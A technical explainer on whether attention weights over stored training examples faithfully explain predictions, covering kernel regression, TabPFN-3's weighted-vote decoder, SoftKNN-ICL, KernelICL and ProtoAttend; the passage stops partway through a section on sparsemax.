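# Attention as an explanation of which stored examples drive a prediction

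## How a model attends to stored examples

Attention is an operation in neural networks that gives each item in a set a weight and returns the weighted average of the items. In a chatbot, the items are words or fragments of words. Some models apply the same operation to whole cases. These models have access to a set of labelled training cases, called the stored examples, and compare each new input, called the query, with them when making a prediction. The attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so each stored example's weight is its share of the total weight.

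People who receive a prediction from such a model often want to know which past cases determined it. Doctors and lawyers already check their judgements against earlier cases. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) cite this habit as a reason to build models whose training cases a user can inspect, and add that financial regulators increasingly demand transparency in automated decisions.

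Suppose a model has five stored patients, a new patient arrives as the query, and the model computes these weights:

| Stored patient | Label | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | ill | 0.40 |
| B | ill | 0.25 |
| C | well | 0.20 |
| D | well | 0.10 |
| E | well | 0.05 |

The weights on the examples labelled ill add up to 0.65, and the weights on those labelled well add up to 0.35. A prediction that consists of these sums is a weighted vote.

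The table names particular patients and gives each one's share of the attention, so it appears to answer the user's question. It requires no extra computation, because the model already computes the weights to make its prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and mentioned that attention might also make models more interpretable. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights are reliable explanations.

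### From a query to a set of weights

The computation starts with an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers, its encoding. Further learned maps turn the encodings into the vectors that attention needs. The query's encoding yields a query vector $q$. Each stored example $n$ yields a key $k_n$, which the model compares with $q$, and a value $v_n$, which is what the example contributes to the output. The score of an example is the dot product $q \cdot k_n$, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, divided by the square root of their dimension $d$. A function called softmax then turns the $N$ scores into weights:

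$$a_n = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The output is $\sum_n a_n v_n$. If the values are labels, it is a weighted vote. If the values are vectors, it is a blended encoding, and a final readout step must then compute the prediction from it.

The division by $\sqrt{d}$ is meant to help training. If the components of two $d$-dimensional vectors are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so scores spread out as $d$ grows. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient is close to zero and the model can barely learn.

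A textbook chapter, *Queries, Keys, and Values*, works through a small example that scores keys by negative squared distance instead of the dot product. A database stores the value 10 under the key 2 and the value 20 under the key 5. An exact lookup for the query 4 finds nothing. A soft lookup scores the two keys −4 and −1, which gives them weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and returns about 19.5.

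The weights depend only on the differences between scores, and they are very sensitive to the size of those differences. In a second case from the same chapter, a key identical to the query receives 0.67 of the weight, and two more distant keys share the rest. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the identical key's weight to 0.99995. The ranking stays the same, but a reader would conclude from the first set of weights that three stored examples mattered, and from the second that only one did. The values do not affect the weights. One of the distant keys has a weight of 0.24 before the multiplication and a value of $(0, 0)$, so its only effect on the output is to dilute the contributions of the other two.

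Large models also repeat the operation many times. Each layer of a Transformer has several heads, which are parallel attention steps with their own learned maps. The original encoder had six layers of eight heads, which makes 48 sets of weights for every word. A single table like the one for the five patients is therefore possible only if the model has one decisive attention step or someone chooses which sets to show or average.

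### Attention between examples

Attention usually relates the parts of one input. When a Transformer translates a sentence, it gives each word weights over only the words of that sentence. Image models do the same with the regions of one picture. *Self-Attention Between Datapoints* (Kossen, Band and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with attention between cases. An ordinary trained network predicts from its parameters $\theta$ and a single input $x$, written $p(y \mid x; \theta)$. The paper's Non-Parametric Transformer also takes the dataset $D$ as input, so the prediction becomes $p(y \mid x, D; \theta)$. Its layers alternate between attention across the rows of a table and attention across the entries within each row. During training, the researchers hide some of the labels, and the model can use the visible labels of other rows to fill them in.

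When a model attends to stored examples, each weight refers to a separate case rather than to a word in the input the user already has. In diagnosis, that case is another patient, and a doctor can read the patient's record and diagnosis and judge whether the comparison is apt. Prototypes, the stored examples that receive substantial weight for a given query, are appealing for this reason. *ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) presents them to the user as the basis of the decision.

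Kossen and colleagues point out that their model can use other examples but can also predict in the ordinary way, from its learned parameters, and that training determines how much it relies on each. In such a model, the attention weights over rows could be perfectly accurate and still describe only part of what produced the prediction.

### Why similar cases count for more

Statisticians had a rule of this form decades before neural networks did. Nadaraya (1964), in *On Estimating Regression*, and Watson (1964), in *Smooth Regression Analysis*, estimated an unknown quantity at a point $x$ by averaging the known labels $y_n$ of other points. The weights come from a kernel $K$, a function that is large for similar pairs and small for dissimilar ones:

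$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_n K(x, x_n)\, y_n}{\sum_m K(x, x_m)}$$

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x_n\rVert^2/2h^2)$, where the bandwidth $h$ controls how fast a point's influence fades with distance.

Softmax attention turns out to be the same rule, applied to encodings. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, give a short derivation for the case where the query vector and all the keys have length one. The squared distance between them is then $\lVert q - k_n\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,q \cdot k_n$, and putting this into the Gaussian kernel gives

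$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q - k_n\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{h^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_n}{h^2}\right).$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every stored example, so it cancels in the division. This leaves the attention formula with $h^2$ in place of $\sqrt{d}$. When the values are labels, the output is a kernel regression in which the stored examples closest to the query get the most weight.

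The bandwidth $h$ affects whether a prediction can be traced to a few stored examples. As $h$ shrinks, all the weight moves to the nearest example. As it grows, every weight approaches $1/N$ and the prediction approaches the overall average for any query. *Queries, Keys, and Values* shows the effect with 40 noisy points scattered around a curve. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the estimate follows individual noisy labels. At 2.0, it flattens out and no point receives more than about 0.05, twice an equal share, so no small group of points determines the prediction even though the weights are exact. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so even the most distant example has some influence. Santos and colleagues show that kernels that cut off at a fixed distance correspond to sparse forms of attention, which do exclude distant examples.

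Classical methods usually measured similarity as distance between the raw features. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) describes attention as learning which examples are relevant from how well they help to predict labels, so two patients who look alike to a doctor may be far apart in the encodings. A Transformer also computes the query vector and the keys with different learned maps, which makes the kernel asymmetric, as Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019) note in *Transformer Dissection*. A stored patient identical to the new one might therefore not receive the highest weight. For this reason, Miftachov and colleagues interpret weights as closeness only in models that apply the same map to queries and stored examples. If the keys differ in length, the algebra above also leaves an extra factor of $\exp(\lVert k_n\rVert^2/2h^2)$ on each weight, which favours examples with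 long keys regardless of their distance from the query.

An early neural version of the weighted vote is the Matching Network, which Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, built to recognise new classes of image from one or a few labelled pictures. The network receives a small "support set" of labelled images $x_i$ together with a new image $\hat{x}$, and computes

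$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i} a(\hat{x}, x_i)\, y_i,$$

where $a$ is a softmax over the cosine similarities between encodings. Cosine similarity is the dot product of vectors scaled to length one, so the derivation above applies directly. Training imitates use. At each step the procedure draws a few classes, a support set and a batch of further images from those classes, and then adjusts the encoder so that the vote comes out right on the batch.

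The team tested the network on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Given one drawing of each of five characters absent from training, the network classified new drawings of them correctly 98.1 per cent of the time. Matching raw pixels by cosine similarity was correct 41.7 per cent of the time. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the learned encoder, which the attention weights do not explain. In a variant, the encoding of each stored image also depended on the rest of the support set. This raised one-shot accuracy on a harder collection, *mini*ImageNet, from 41.2 to 44.2 per cent, but it meant that a key no longer described one example alone.

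### Where the stored examples are kept

Some systems, such as ProtoAttend, keep the examples in a database alongside a trained network. The database can be as large as the whole training set, and the encoder has usually been trained on the same examples. They can therefore affect a prediction through both the attention weights and the network's parameters, but the attention weights reflect only the first effect.

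In other systems, the examples arrive with the query in the model's context, the input it processes when it predicts. Predicting from these examples without changing the parameters is called in-context learning. Matching Networks already did this whenever they received a support set of unfamiliar classes. A language model does it when a prompt contains a few worked examples. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained network that does it by taking a whole labelled table as context and predicting the labels of new rows. One such model, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), learned its parameters entirely from synthetic tables, so a hospital's patient records can influence its predictions only through the context.

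That rules out the second route, but the first still involves more than a single set of weights. In a deep in-context learner, the stored examples typically attend to one another for many layers before the final prediction. By then, the encoding of one example may contain a good deal of information about the others.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that earlier research had often treated as one. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

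They use an invented system to show that highlighting supposedly important words in a text can convince and help users without reflecting how the model reached its answers. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they rely on the model more when it is right and do better at their task.

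A list of past patients could mislead in a similar way. A doctor who sees the records of several people with the predicted disease will probably find them persuasive, whether or not the model used them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They argue that a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same testing as an explanation added afterwards.

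They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and so always loses something. They leave open how to measure the degree, and later work has tried to answer that question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The scores in an explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered. Without the second condition, a test could put the model in states it never had to handle in training, and its behaviour there might reveal little about how it made the original prediction.

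## Predictions computed as a weighted vote of stored labels

Attention weights explain a prediction most fully when the model's last step is a weighted vote. In the five-patient example, anyone with the table can redo the addition that gives a 0.65 probability of illness. TabPFN-3, a popular tabular foundation model that Prior Labs released in May 2026, classifies this way.

### The TabPFN-3 decoder

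TabPFN-3 does a good deal of computation before the vote. It first adds an encoding of the label to the cells of every training row. It then relates each cell to the rest of its column and compresses each row into one vector. Finally, a Transformer lets the training rows attend to one another and the query attend to the training rows.

The readout, which Prior Labs call the many-class decoder, starts from the row encodings in the last layer of that Transformer. As usual, separate learned maps produce the keys and the query vector. The decoder splits these vectors among $H$ heads, and each head computes its own softmax weights over all $N$ training rows. The values are the labels themselves, written as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the row's class and 0 everywhere else. The decoder takes the weighted average of the labels in each head and then averages over the heads:

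$$p = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n^{(h)}\, y_n, \qquad a_n^{(h)} = \operatorname{softmax}_n\!\left(\frac{q^{(h)}\cdot k_n^{(h)}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)$$

Here $D_h$ is the dimension of the vectors in one head. In ordinary attention, each head applies its own map to the values, so no single list of weights describes the output. In this decoder, all heads share the same unaltered labels, and the two sums can change places:

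$$p = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar a_n\, y_n, \qquad \bar a_n = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_n^{(h)}$$

If one head gives patient A a weight of 0.7 and another gives 0.1, only the average of 0.4 affects the prediction. The averaged weights are non-negative and sum to one, and one number per training row is enough to reproduce $p$.

The decoder then clips values of $p$ that are too close to zero and takes the logarithm. A softmax at the end of the classifier undoes the logarithm, because $\exp(\log p_c) = p_c$ and the class probabilities already sum to one. The user therefore receives the weighted vote, changed only by the clipping.

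The decoder rescales the query vectors according to the number of training rows, which affects how concentrated the weights are and helps the model handle tables much larger than those it was trained on. A top weight of 5 per cent in a small table is therefore not directly comparable to one of 5 per cent in a large table.

Earlier versions of TabPFN ended in a small network with a fixed number of outputs, one for each class. Prior Labs introduced the decoder mainly to remove that restriction, not to explain predictions, though other parts of the trained model still limit it to 160 classes. The regression version of TabPFN-3 does not have the decoder, so a predicted blood pressure or house price comes with no list of votes.

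The successor model, TabPFN-3.5, keeps the weighted vote. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes how the model stores the decoder's keys to reuse them for later queries. One set of parameters now serves both classification and regression, but only classification uses the vote. PyPI's *TabPFN* page lists TabPFN-3.5 as the default. According to the same page, queries do not affect one another once the model has processed the training rows, so a patient's table of weights does not depend on who else is in the batch.

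### Reading out the votes for a heart patient

According to Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026), a tool for extracting these weights was released in August 2026. In *See Which Training Rows Drive a TabPFN Prediction*, Kalfon demonstrates the tool on Heart Statlog, a dataset of 270 patients with 13 features each and a label for heart disease. Kalfon uses 200 patients for training, 89 of whom have the disease, and 70 for testing.

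The tool returns one weight for every pair of a test patient and a training patient. A second function adds up the weights in each class. Kalfon picks the test patient whose vote is closest to 50 per cent, lists the ten training patients with the largest weights, and notes that the prediction still uses all 200. The tool requires a local copy of the model because Prior Labs' hosted service does not give access to the layer.

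The walk-through holds constant two settings that could otherwise make the final probabilities differ from the votes. The first is a temperature, which divides the logarithms of the votes before the last softmax. A temperature of 1 has no effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares the votes and rescales them, so 0.65 against 0.35 would become about 0.78 against 0.22. The second setting, which Kalfon switches off, adjusts the probabilities for unequal class sizes and could reverse a close vote.

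By default, TabPFN-3 runs as an ensemble of eight estimators, which make predictions from differently ordered and transformed versions of the table. The model then combines these predictions. Each estimator has its own attention weights, but the tool returns only one set. Kalfon averages the row encodings over the estimators when drawing maps of the patients, but does not explain how the tool combines the weights.

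Whether averaged weights reproduce the model's prediction depends on how the model combines its estimators. Suppose two estimators give heart disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, and so does a vote using the average of the two sets of weights. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and then applying a softmax gives 0.75, which the averaged weights do not reproduce. A user can check whether the weights reproduce the prediction by comparing the votes with the probabilities that the model returns. The walk-through computes both but does not compare them.

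### What "exact" covers

Kalfon calls the table of weights exact. This is correct for a single estimator with those settings, because the prediction is the sum of the labels, each multiplied by its weight. Such an explanation is faithful to the last step by construction and does not require approximating the model.

The table doesn't show how the weights arose. When the decoder compares the query with patient A, A's key already contains information about A's label and the other training patients, and the query's encoding contains information gathered from the labelled rows over many layers. The earlier layers may therefore have almost determined the class, leaving the decoder only to give weight to rows with the matching label. The arithmetic would still be exact, but the listed patients would be a poor account of how the model arrived at the class. The table would also miss any effect that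 a row with a small decoder weight had through the earlier layers, which could be detected by removing the row.

The maps in Kalfon's walk-through illustrate how much the encoding changes the data before the vote. On the map of raw features, the lines from a test patient to the patients with the largest weights can cross much of the plot. On the map of encodings, the lines tend to stay within clearer regions of one class. Kalfon warns that both maps reduce many dimensions to two, so they show distance only roughly. Still, the patients with the largest weights need not resemble the test patient in any way that a doctor would recognise.

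### Training a Transformer to act as a nearest-neighbour rule

Prior Labs credit part of their design to SoftKNN-ICL, a model built for explanation from the start. Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning*, started from the k-nearest-neighbours rule, which finds the $k$ stored examples most similar to a query and takes a majority vote of their labels. The rule is easy to follow, but someone must choose $k$ and a similarity measure for each dataset. SoftKNN-ICL replaces both choices with a 12-layer Transformer that encodes the stored examples and the query together. A softmax over the query's similarities to the stored examples gives the weights, and the prediction is the weighted average of the stored labels. The model was trained on 24.6 million synthetic datasets to make these predictions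 accurate.

The team compared its AUC with that of other models on 30 small real datasets. For two classes, AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Model | Examples used in the vote | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 1 | 0.750 |
| Ordinary nearest neighbours | 5 | 0.827 |
| SoftKNN-ICL | 1 | 0.775 |
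| SoftKNN-ICL | 5 | 0.846 |
| SoftKNN-ICL | 10 | 0.861 |
| SoftKNN-ICL | all | 0.880 |
| The original TabPFN | no explicit vote | 0.886 |

With all examples in the vote, the model comes within 0.006 of the original TabPFN, and the difference in their average ranks was not statistically significant. The rows for 1, 5 and 10 examples matter if a user will be shown only the examples with the largest weights, because a prediction made from the top ten differs from the full model's prediction and is somewhat worse.

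On artificial two-dimensional data, Koshil and colleagues observed that the number of examples with substantial weight varies between queries. When the nearest points clearly belong to one class, a few of them receive most of the weight, but the weight spreads over more points where the classes mix. The model also tended to give more weight to examples of a single class, as one would expect if the encodings already contain much of the answer.

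The team left out the usual ensemble because it would make the predictions harder to follow. They acknowledge that although the vote is transparent, the choice of which stored examples vote "remains unclear". They also say they have not yet tested the explanations on users.

A small change to such a design can mean that the prediction is no longer a weighted vote. Koshil and colleagues mention a related model by Arbel, Salinas and Hutter that also combines labels by attention but then passes the result through a non-linear network. A list of its weights would look just like SoftKNN-ICL's, but adding up the weights by class would not give the prediction.

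### When a weight measures distance

A weighted vote alone does not justify assuming that the first patient in a list of similar patients is the closest to the query, though a user will probably assume so. KernelICL, a method from Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), attempts to provide that justification. *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning* distinguishes four levels of constraint on the last step of a model.

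| Level | Constraint | What a user can conclude from a weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0, opaque | None | There may be no weights to inspect |
| 1, mechanistic | The prediction is a weighted average of labels | How much this label counts in the sum |
| 2, geometric | Queries and stored examples also share one encoding map | How similar the two encodings are in a common space |
| 3, distance-based | The weight also depends only on distance, and falls as distance grows | How near the stored example is to the query in that space |

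The TabPFN-3 decoder reaches level 1 but not level 2, because it uses different learned maps for queries and keys. SoftKNN-ICL also reaches only level 1, because its Transformer treats stored examples and queries differently. Its designers suggest rewriting its similarity as a learned distance, but that would require further constraints on the encodings.

If different functions encode the new patient and the stored patients, the distance between their encodings does not reliably measure how similar the patients are. A stored patient identical to the new one can get a different encoding, so it may not be the nearest. Coordinates from two city maps with different scales and orientations have the same problem, because subtracting one from the other does not give the distance between two places.

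KernelICL builds on TabICL, a tabular foundation model with the same three kinds of processing as TabPFN-3. In TabICL, a stored row enters the last Transformer with its label attached and a query enters without one, so a stored patient and an identical query patient receive different encodings. KernelICL passes every stored row through this Transformer a second time, as if it were a query, and uses only the second encoding in the vote, so identical records receive the same one. The second pass adds little encoding time on small tables but nearly doubles it on very large ones. The stored labels can still affect the second encoding, because the second copy of a row can attend to the labelled first copy.

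Miftachov and colleagues replaced TabICL's final network with one of three kernels and retrained the model on synthetic data. The dot-product kernel is ordinary softmax attention, the Gaussian kernel weights examples by distance, and the kNN kernel gives equal weight to the $k$ nearest examples and none to the rest.

On 55 two-class datasets, the three versions of KernelICL classified between 82.79 and 82.88 per cent of cases correctly. The fairest comparison, a model that was retrained in the same way but kept an unconstrained network as its last step, reached 82.91 per cent. TabICL reached 83.05 per cent as a single model and 83.33 per cent as an ensemble. None of the differences in average rank between KernelICL and the TabICL models was statistically significant. CatBoost, a strong conventional method, reached 81.47 per cent.

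Anyone who wants the weights can therefore use the weighted vote with very little loss of accuracy. However, an unconstrained network and a simple average of neighbours perform almost equally well on top of the same encoder, which suggests that the last step contributes little and that most of the accuracy comes from the encoder, as it did in Matching Networks.

ModernNCA reaches the distance-based level by a simpler route. Ye, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Nearest Neighbor for Tabular Data*, updated a 2004 method called Neighbourhood Components Analysis, which learns a map that brings examples with the same label closer together. ModernNCA encodes every row with the same neural network $\phi$ and predicts

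$$\hat y = \sum_n \frac{\exp(-\operatorname{dist}^2(\phi(x), \phi(x_n)))}{\sum_m \exp(-\operatorname{dist}^2(\phi(x), \phi(x_m)))}\, y_n.$$

The same formula works for regression, with numbers in place of one-hot labels. Across 300 datasets, the model ranked first in classification and just behind CatBoost in regression.

Unlike the in-context learners, ModernNCA encodes each row separately, so a stored example's encoding describes that example alone. However, it needs training on every new dataset, so the stored examples shape its parameters as well as supplying the labels for the vote. TabR, an earlier model that Ye and colleagues simplified, does not use a vote. It adds a learned correction to each neighbour's encoded label, combines the results with the query's own encoding, and passes the sum through another network.

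### From "interpretable" to "inspectable"

The first version of the KernelICL paper claimed to offer interpretable foundation models. The version for a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference reports the same benchmark results but replaces "interpretable" with "inspectable" and claims "prediction-layer inspectability". This means that a user can see which training cases enter the last step and with what weights. The method supports this narrower claim, but it doesn't make the whole model interpretable, because the encoder is still a deep Transformer whose workings nobody has explained.

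The introduction goes further, suggesting that a practitioner could use the retrieved cases to validate the model's logic. In its example from a diabetes dataset, KernelICL wrongly predicts diabetes for a 67-year-old with a glucose level of 194. The three neighbours shown all have diabetes, with glucose levels of 190, 197 and 195. According to the paper, the practitioner would notice that these patients are much younger and might overrule the model. But their ages are 66, 39 and 55, so the first is only a year younger than the patient. People can easily read an explanation into three examples, even one that the examples don't support.

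Miftachov and colleagues ran a more systematic and informative check on the same data, measuring how closely the five nearest neighbours of each of 154 test patients matched that patient on every feature. Compared with ordinary nearest neighbours, KernelICL's neighbours matched more closely on glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors in the medical literature, and less closely on insulin and skin thickness. Accuracy rose from 68.8 to 75.3 per cent. The researchers add that only further clinical work could determine whether the learned similarity's emphasis on known risk factors reflects the causes of the disease.

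### Attended rows with negative weight

A weighted average of stored labels always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If house prices rise steadily with floor area, averaging the prices of smaller houses will underestimate the price of a larger one. Some methods therefore use attention weights to fit a small linear model to the stored rows around each query, instead of averaging their labels.

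Take three stored examples with a single feature, at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, each with an attention weight of one third, and a query at $x = 4$. A vote averages the three labels. A straight line fitted to the same three points by least squares and extended to the query gives

$$\hat y = -\tfrac{2}{3}\,y_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,y_2 + \tfrac{4}{3}\,y_3.$$

The effective weights still sum to one, but the first is negative: raising the first example's label lowers the prediction. With labels 0, 0 and 1, the vote gives 0.33 and the line gives 1.33. In general, an example with attention weight $a_n$ has the effective weight

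$$a_n\left(1 + \frac{(x - \bar x)(x_n - \bar x)}{s^2}\right),$$

where $\bar x$ and $s^2$ are the attention-weighted mean and variance of the stored feature values. It turns negative when the example lies far enough from the mean on the side opposite the query. A user who took the attention weights for votes would get both the size and the direction of that example's contribution wrong.

*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* introduces one such method, attention lasso. The lasso is a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The method trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and scores each stored example by the share of trees that put it in the same final group as the query. A softmax turns these scores into weights, which the method uses to fit a lasso. It then blends this lasso with an ordinary one fitted to all the data. The blend had lower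 error than the ordinary lasso on 11 of 12 datasets. However, the weights would be a poor guide to which cases were decisive, because the scores lie between 0 and 1. Without a temperature setting, the largest softmax weight is therefore at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the smallest, and with 200 stored examples no weight can exceed about 1.4 per cent.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) applies a similar idea to a tabular foundation model. Its method, TICL³, first fits one linear model to the whole dataset. For each query, it retrieves the stored rows with the most similar encodings and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. It then adds the two models' outputs to get a score for each class. As in the example above, scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so TICL³ clips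 them and rescales them into probabilities.

The linear models in TICL³ also learn from the foundation model's predicted probabilities for the stored rows instead of from their labels. A patient labeled "ill" might therefore have a target of 0.3. The method explains a prediction with a list of features whose contributions add up to the class score. Across 386 evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model. Eisenberg and colleagues concede that the contributions do not explain how features affected the choice of rows. SoftKNN-ICL, by Koshil and colleagues, has much the same gap.

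### When a short list is enough

Even a pure vote can involve hundreds or thousands of rows, and an interface will usually show only a few. There is a simple condition under which those few settle the predicted class. Let $L_c$ be the total weight of the listed examples with label $c$, and let $U$ be the total weight of all unlisted examples. In the worst case for class $c$, every unlisted example belongs to its strongest rival. The final vote for $c$ is then $L_c$, and no rival can have more than the largest listed rival weight plus $U$. Class $c$ is therefore certain to win if

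$$L_c > \max_{r \neq c} L_r + U.$$

Patient A alone does not meet this condition, because A's weight of 0.40 is less than the unlisted weight of 0.60. Patients A and B together have a weight of 0.65, which is more than the unlisted 0.35, so the predicted class is "ill" whatever the labels of C, D and E.

With two classes, the condition requires the listed examples of the winning class to hold more than half of all the weight. Adding examples of losing classes to the list makes a difference only when there are three or more classes, and even then not always. Suppose the listed examples of one class hold 0.45 of the weight. If the list contains nothing else, the remaining 0.55 could all belong to one rival class. If the list also includes examples of two rival classes with 0.20 each, only 0.15 is left, so no rival can exceed 0.35 and the first class is certain to win without a majority.

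The condition is hard to meet with a short list when the vote is close. If the winning class has 51 per cent of the vote, the examples from that class left off the list must hold less than 1 per cent of the total weight. Kalfon's walk-through displays the top ten rows for the most uncertain test patient, the case where ten rows are least likely to be enough. Confident predictions can also need long lists. If 100 training patients share 90 per cent of the vote equally, the list needs 56 of them to pass one half.

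A list long enough to settle the class may still leave the probability uncertain. From A and B alone, a user knows only that the probability of illness lies between 0.65 and 1. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. If a clinic orders a test whenever the risk exceeds 10 per cent, patient A's 0.40 alone justifies the test. Showing that a patient's risk is below 10 per cent takes a much longer list, because the healthy patients on it must hold more than 90 per cent of the weight.

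This analysis assumes the weights stay fixed. The condition applies to the final sum, so we can't use it to predict what the model would do if we deleted the unlisted examples and ran it again.

### How many examples a prediction uses

The length of a sufficient list depends on the labels. Miftachov and colleagues use a different measure, perplexity, which depends only on how the weights are spread:

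$$\operatorname{PPL}(a) = \exp\!\left(-\sum_n a_n \ln a_n\right)$$

If $k$ examples share the weight equally, the perplexity is $k$, so it serves as an effective number of examples. For the five patients it is about 4.1, close to the maximum of 5, although two patients are enough to determine the predicted class.

The two measures can differ far more than that. If one example has a weight of 0.55 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.45 equally, the first alone determines the class, but the perplexity is about 45. If there are only two examples, with opposite labels and weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the perplexity is about 2, although the first still determines the class, by a margin of 0.02. Perplexity gives a reasonable idea of how many examples someone would have to read to understand the whole vote, but not of how many were decisive.

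Miftachov and colleagues divided perplexity by the number of stored examples to compare datasets of different sizes. They chose each kernel's scale or the number of neighbours by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out parts of the training data.

| KernelICL version | Accuracy (%) | Relative perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, tuned for accuracy | 82.87 | 28.63 |
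| Dot-product kernel, tuned for accuracy | 82.88 | 28.81 |
| kNN kernel, tuned for accuracy | 82.79 | 11.89 |
| kNN kernel, five neighbours | 81.28 | 0.28 |

The most accurate settings spread the weight across many training rows. In the diabetes data, which has 491 training rows, a relative perplexity of 29 per cent would correspond to about 140 patients. In the largest of the 55 datasets, even 10 per cent would mean more than 8,000 rows, too many for anyone to read. The researchers accept that the most accurate settings may not allow adequate inspection.

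Sharing one map between queries and stored examples concentrates the weights somewhat. With separate maps, relative perplexity rose from 28.6 to 40.6 per cent for the Gaussian kernel and from 28.8 to 47.4 per cent for the dot product, and accuracy fell slightly. Users can concentrate the weights further by changing the scale after training. When this brings relative perplexity below 20 per cent, the Gaussian kernel is more accurate than the dot product, and below 10 per cent the kNN kernel is the most accurate of the three.

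Using exactly five neighbours makes predictions about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than using the tuned kNN kernel. But the five rows on the screen are then all the rows in the vote, because the kNN kernel gives every other stored example a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, can also give zero weights. A doctor who intends to read the cases may well find the complete list worth the lower accuracy. At a similar number of neighbours, KernelICL is still about 5 points more accurate than nearest neighbours on the raw features, and this advantage comes entirely from the encoder.

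## Predictions computed from blended encodings of prototypes

Some models that attend to stored examples average the examples' value vectors into a blended encoding, and a readout then computes the prediction from it. This extra step makes the attention weights harder to interpret than they are in a weighted vote.

ProtoAttend, which Arık and Pfister developed at Google Cloud in 2019, computes each prediction from a blend of prototype encodings. They wanted each decision to rest on a few stored examples that a user could look at. The 2020 journal version keeps the original benchmark figures and adds a user study.

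### How ProtoAttend computes a prediction

One encoder processes the query and all the stored examples. It can be any standard network for images, text or tables. Three small layers then turn its output into a query vector, a key and a value. The model compares the query vector with the keys in the usual way to obtain a weight $a_n$ for each stored example.

The query has a value vector of its own, $v$, which the model can mix with the stored examples' values $v_n$ in a proportion $\alpha$:

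$$\hat y(\alpha) = g\Big((1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha \sum_n a_n v_n\Big)$$

The readout $g$ is a linear layer. At $\alpha = 0$ the model predicts from the input alone, and attention has no effect. At $\alpha = 1$ it predicts from the stored examples alone, and the query affects the prediction only through the attention weights.

Training minimises $L(0) + L(0.5) + L(1)$, where $L(\alpha)$ is the classification error of $\hat y(\alpha)$. On the main image datasets, each training step uses a new random sample of only 1,024 stored pictures, because the encoder must process the whole sample at every step. The finished model can compute the keys and values once and keep them, so it uses a database of 32,768 pictures on these datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, training took 4.45 times as long as for an ordinary network.

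The formula doesn't contain the stored labels. The values come only from the stored inputs, so someone could relabel every picture in the finished model's database without changing a single prediction. ProtoAttend uses those labels for a confidence score instead:

$$C = \sum_n a_n\, \mathbf{1}[y_n = \hat y]$$

This is the share of the weight on examples whose label matches the predicted class. It equals the weighted vote for that class, but the model computes it after making its prediction by another method. An optional term in the training loss rewards weight on examples that share the query's true label.

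### Softmax, sparsemax and the number of prototypes

Softmax gives some weight to all 32,768 pictures. ProtoAttend can use sparsemax instead, a function that Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, designed so that some weights would be exactly zero. Sparsemax takes the scores $z_n$ and finds the closest set of numbers that are non-negative and sum to one. The solution subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

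$$a_n = \max(0,\; z_n - \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the number that makes the weights sum to one. Suppose three stored pictures, P, Q and R, have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Softmax gives them weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. For sparsemax, $\tau$ is 0.4, so P gets 0.6, Q gets 0.4 and R gets 0. If P's score were at least one point above each of the others, sparsemax would give P all the weight.

The threshold depends only on the examples above it, so deleting R would not change the other weights. R also has no indirect effect on the trained model's prediction, because the encoder processes each stored example separately. R may still have affected the parameters during training.

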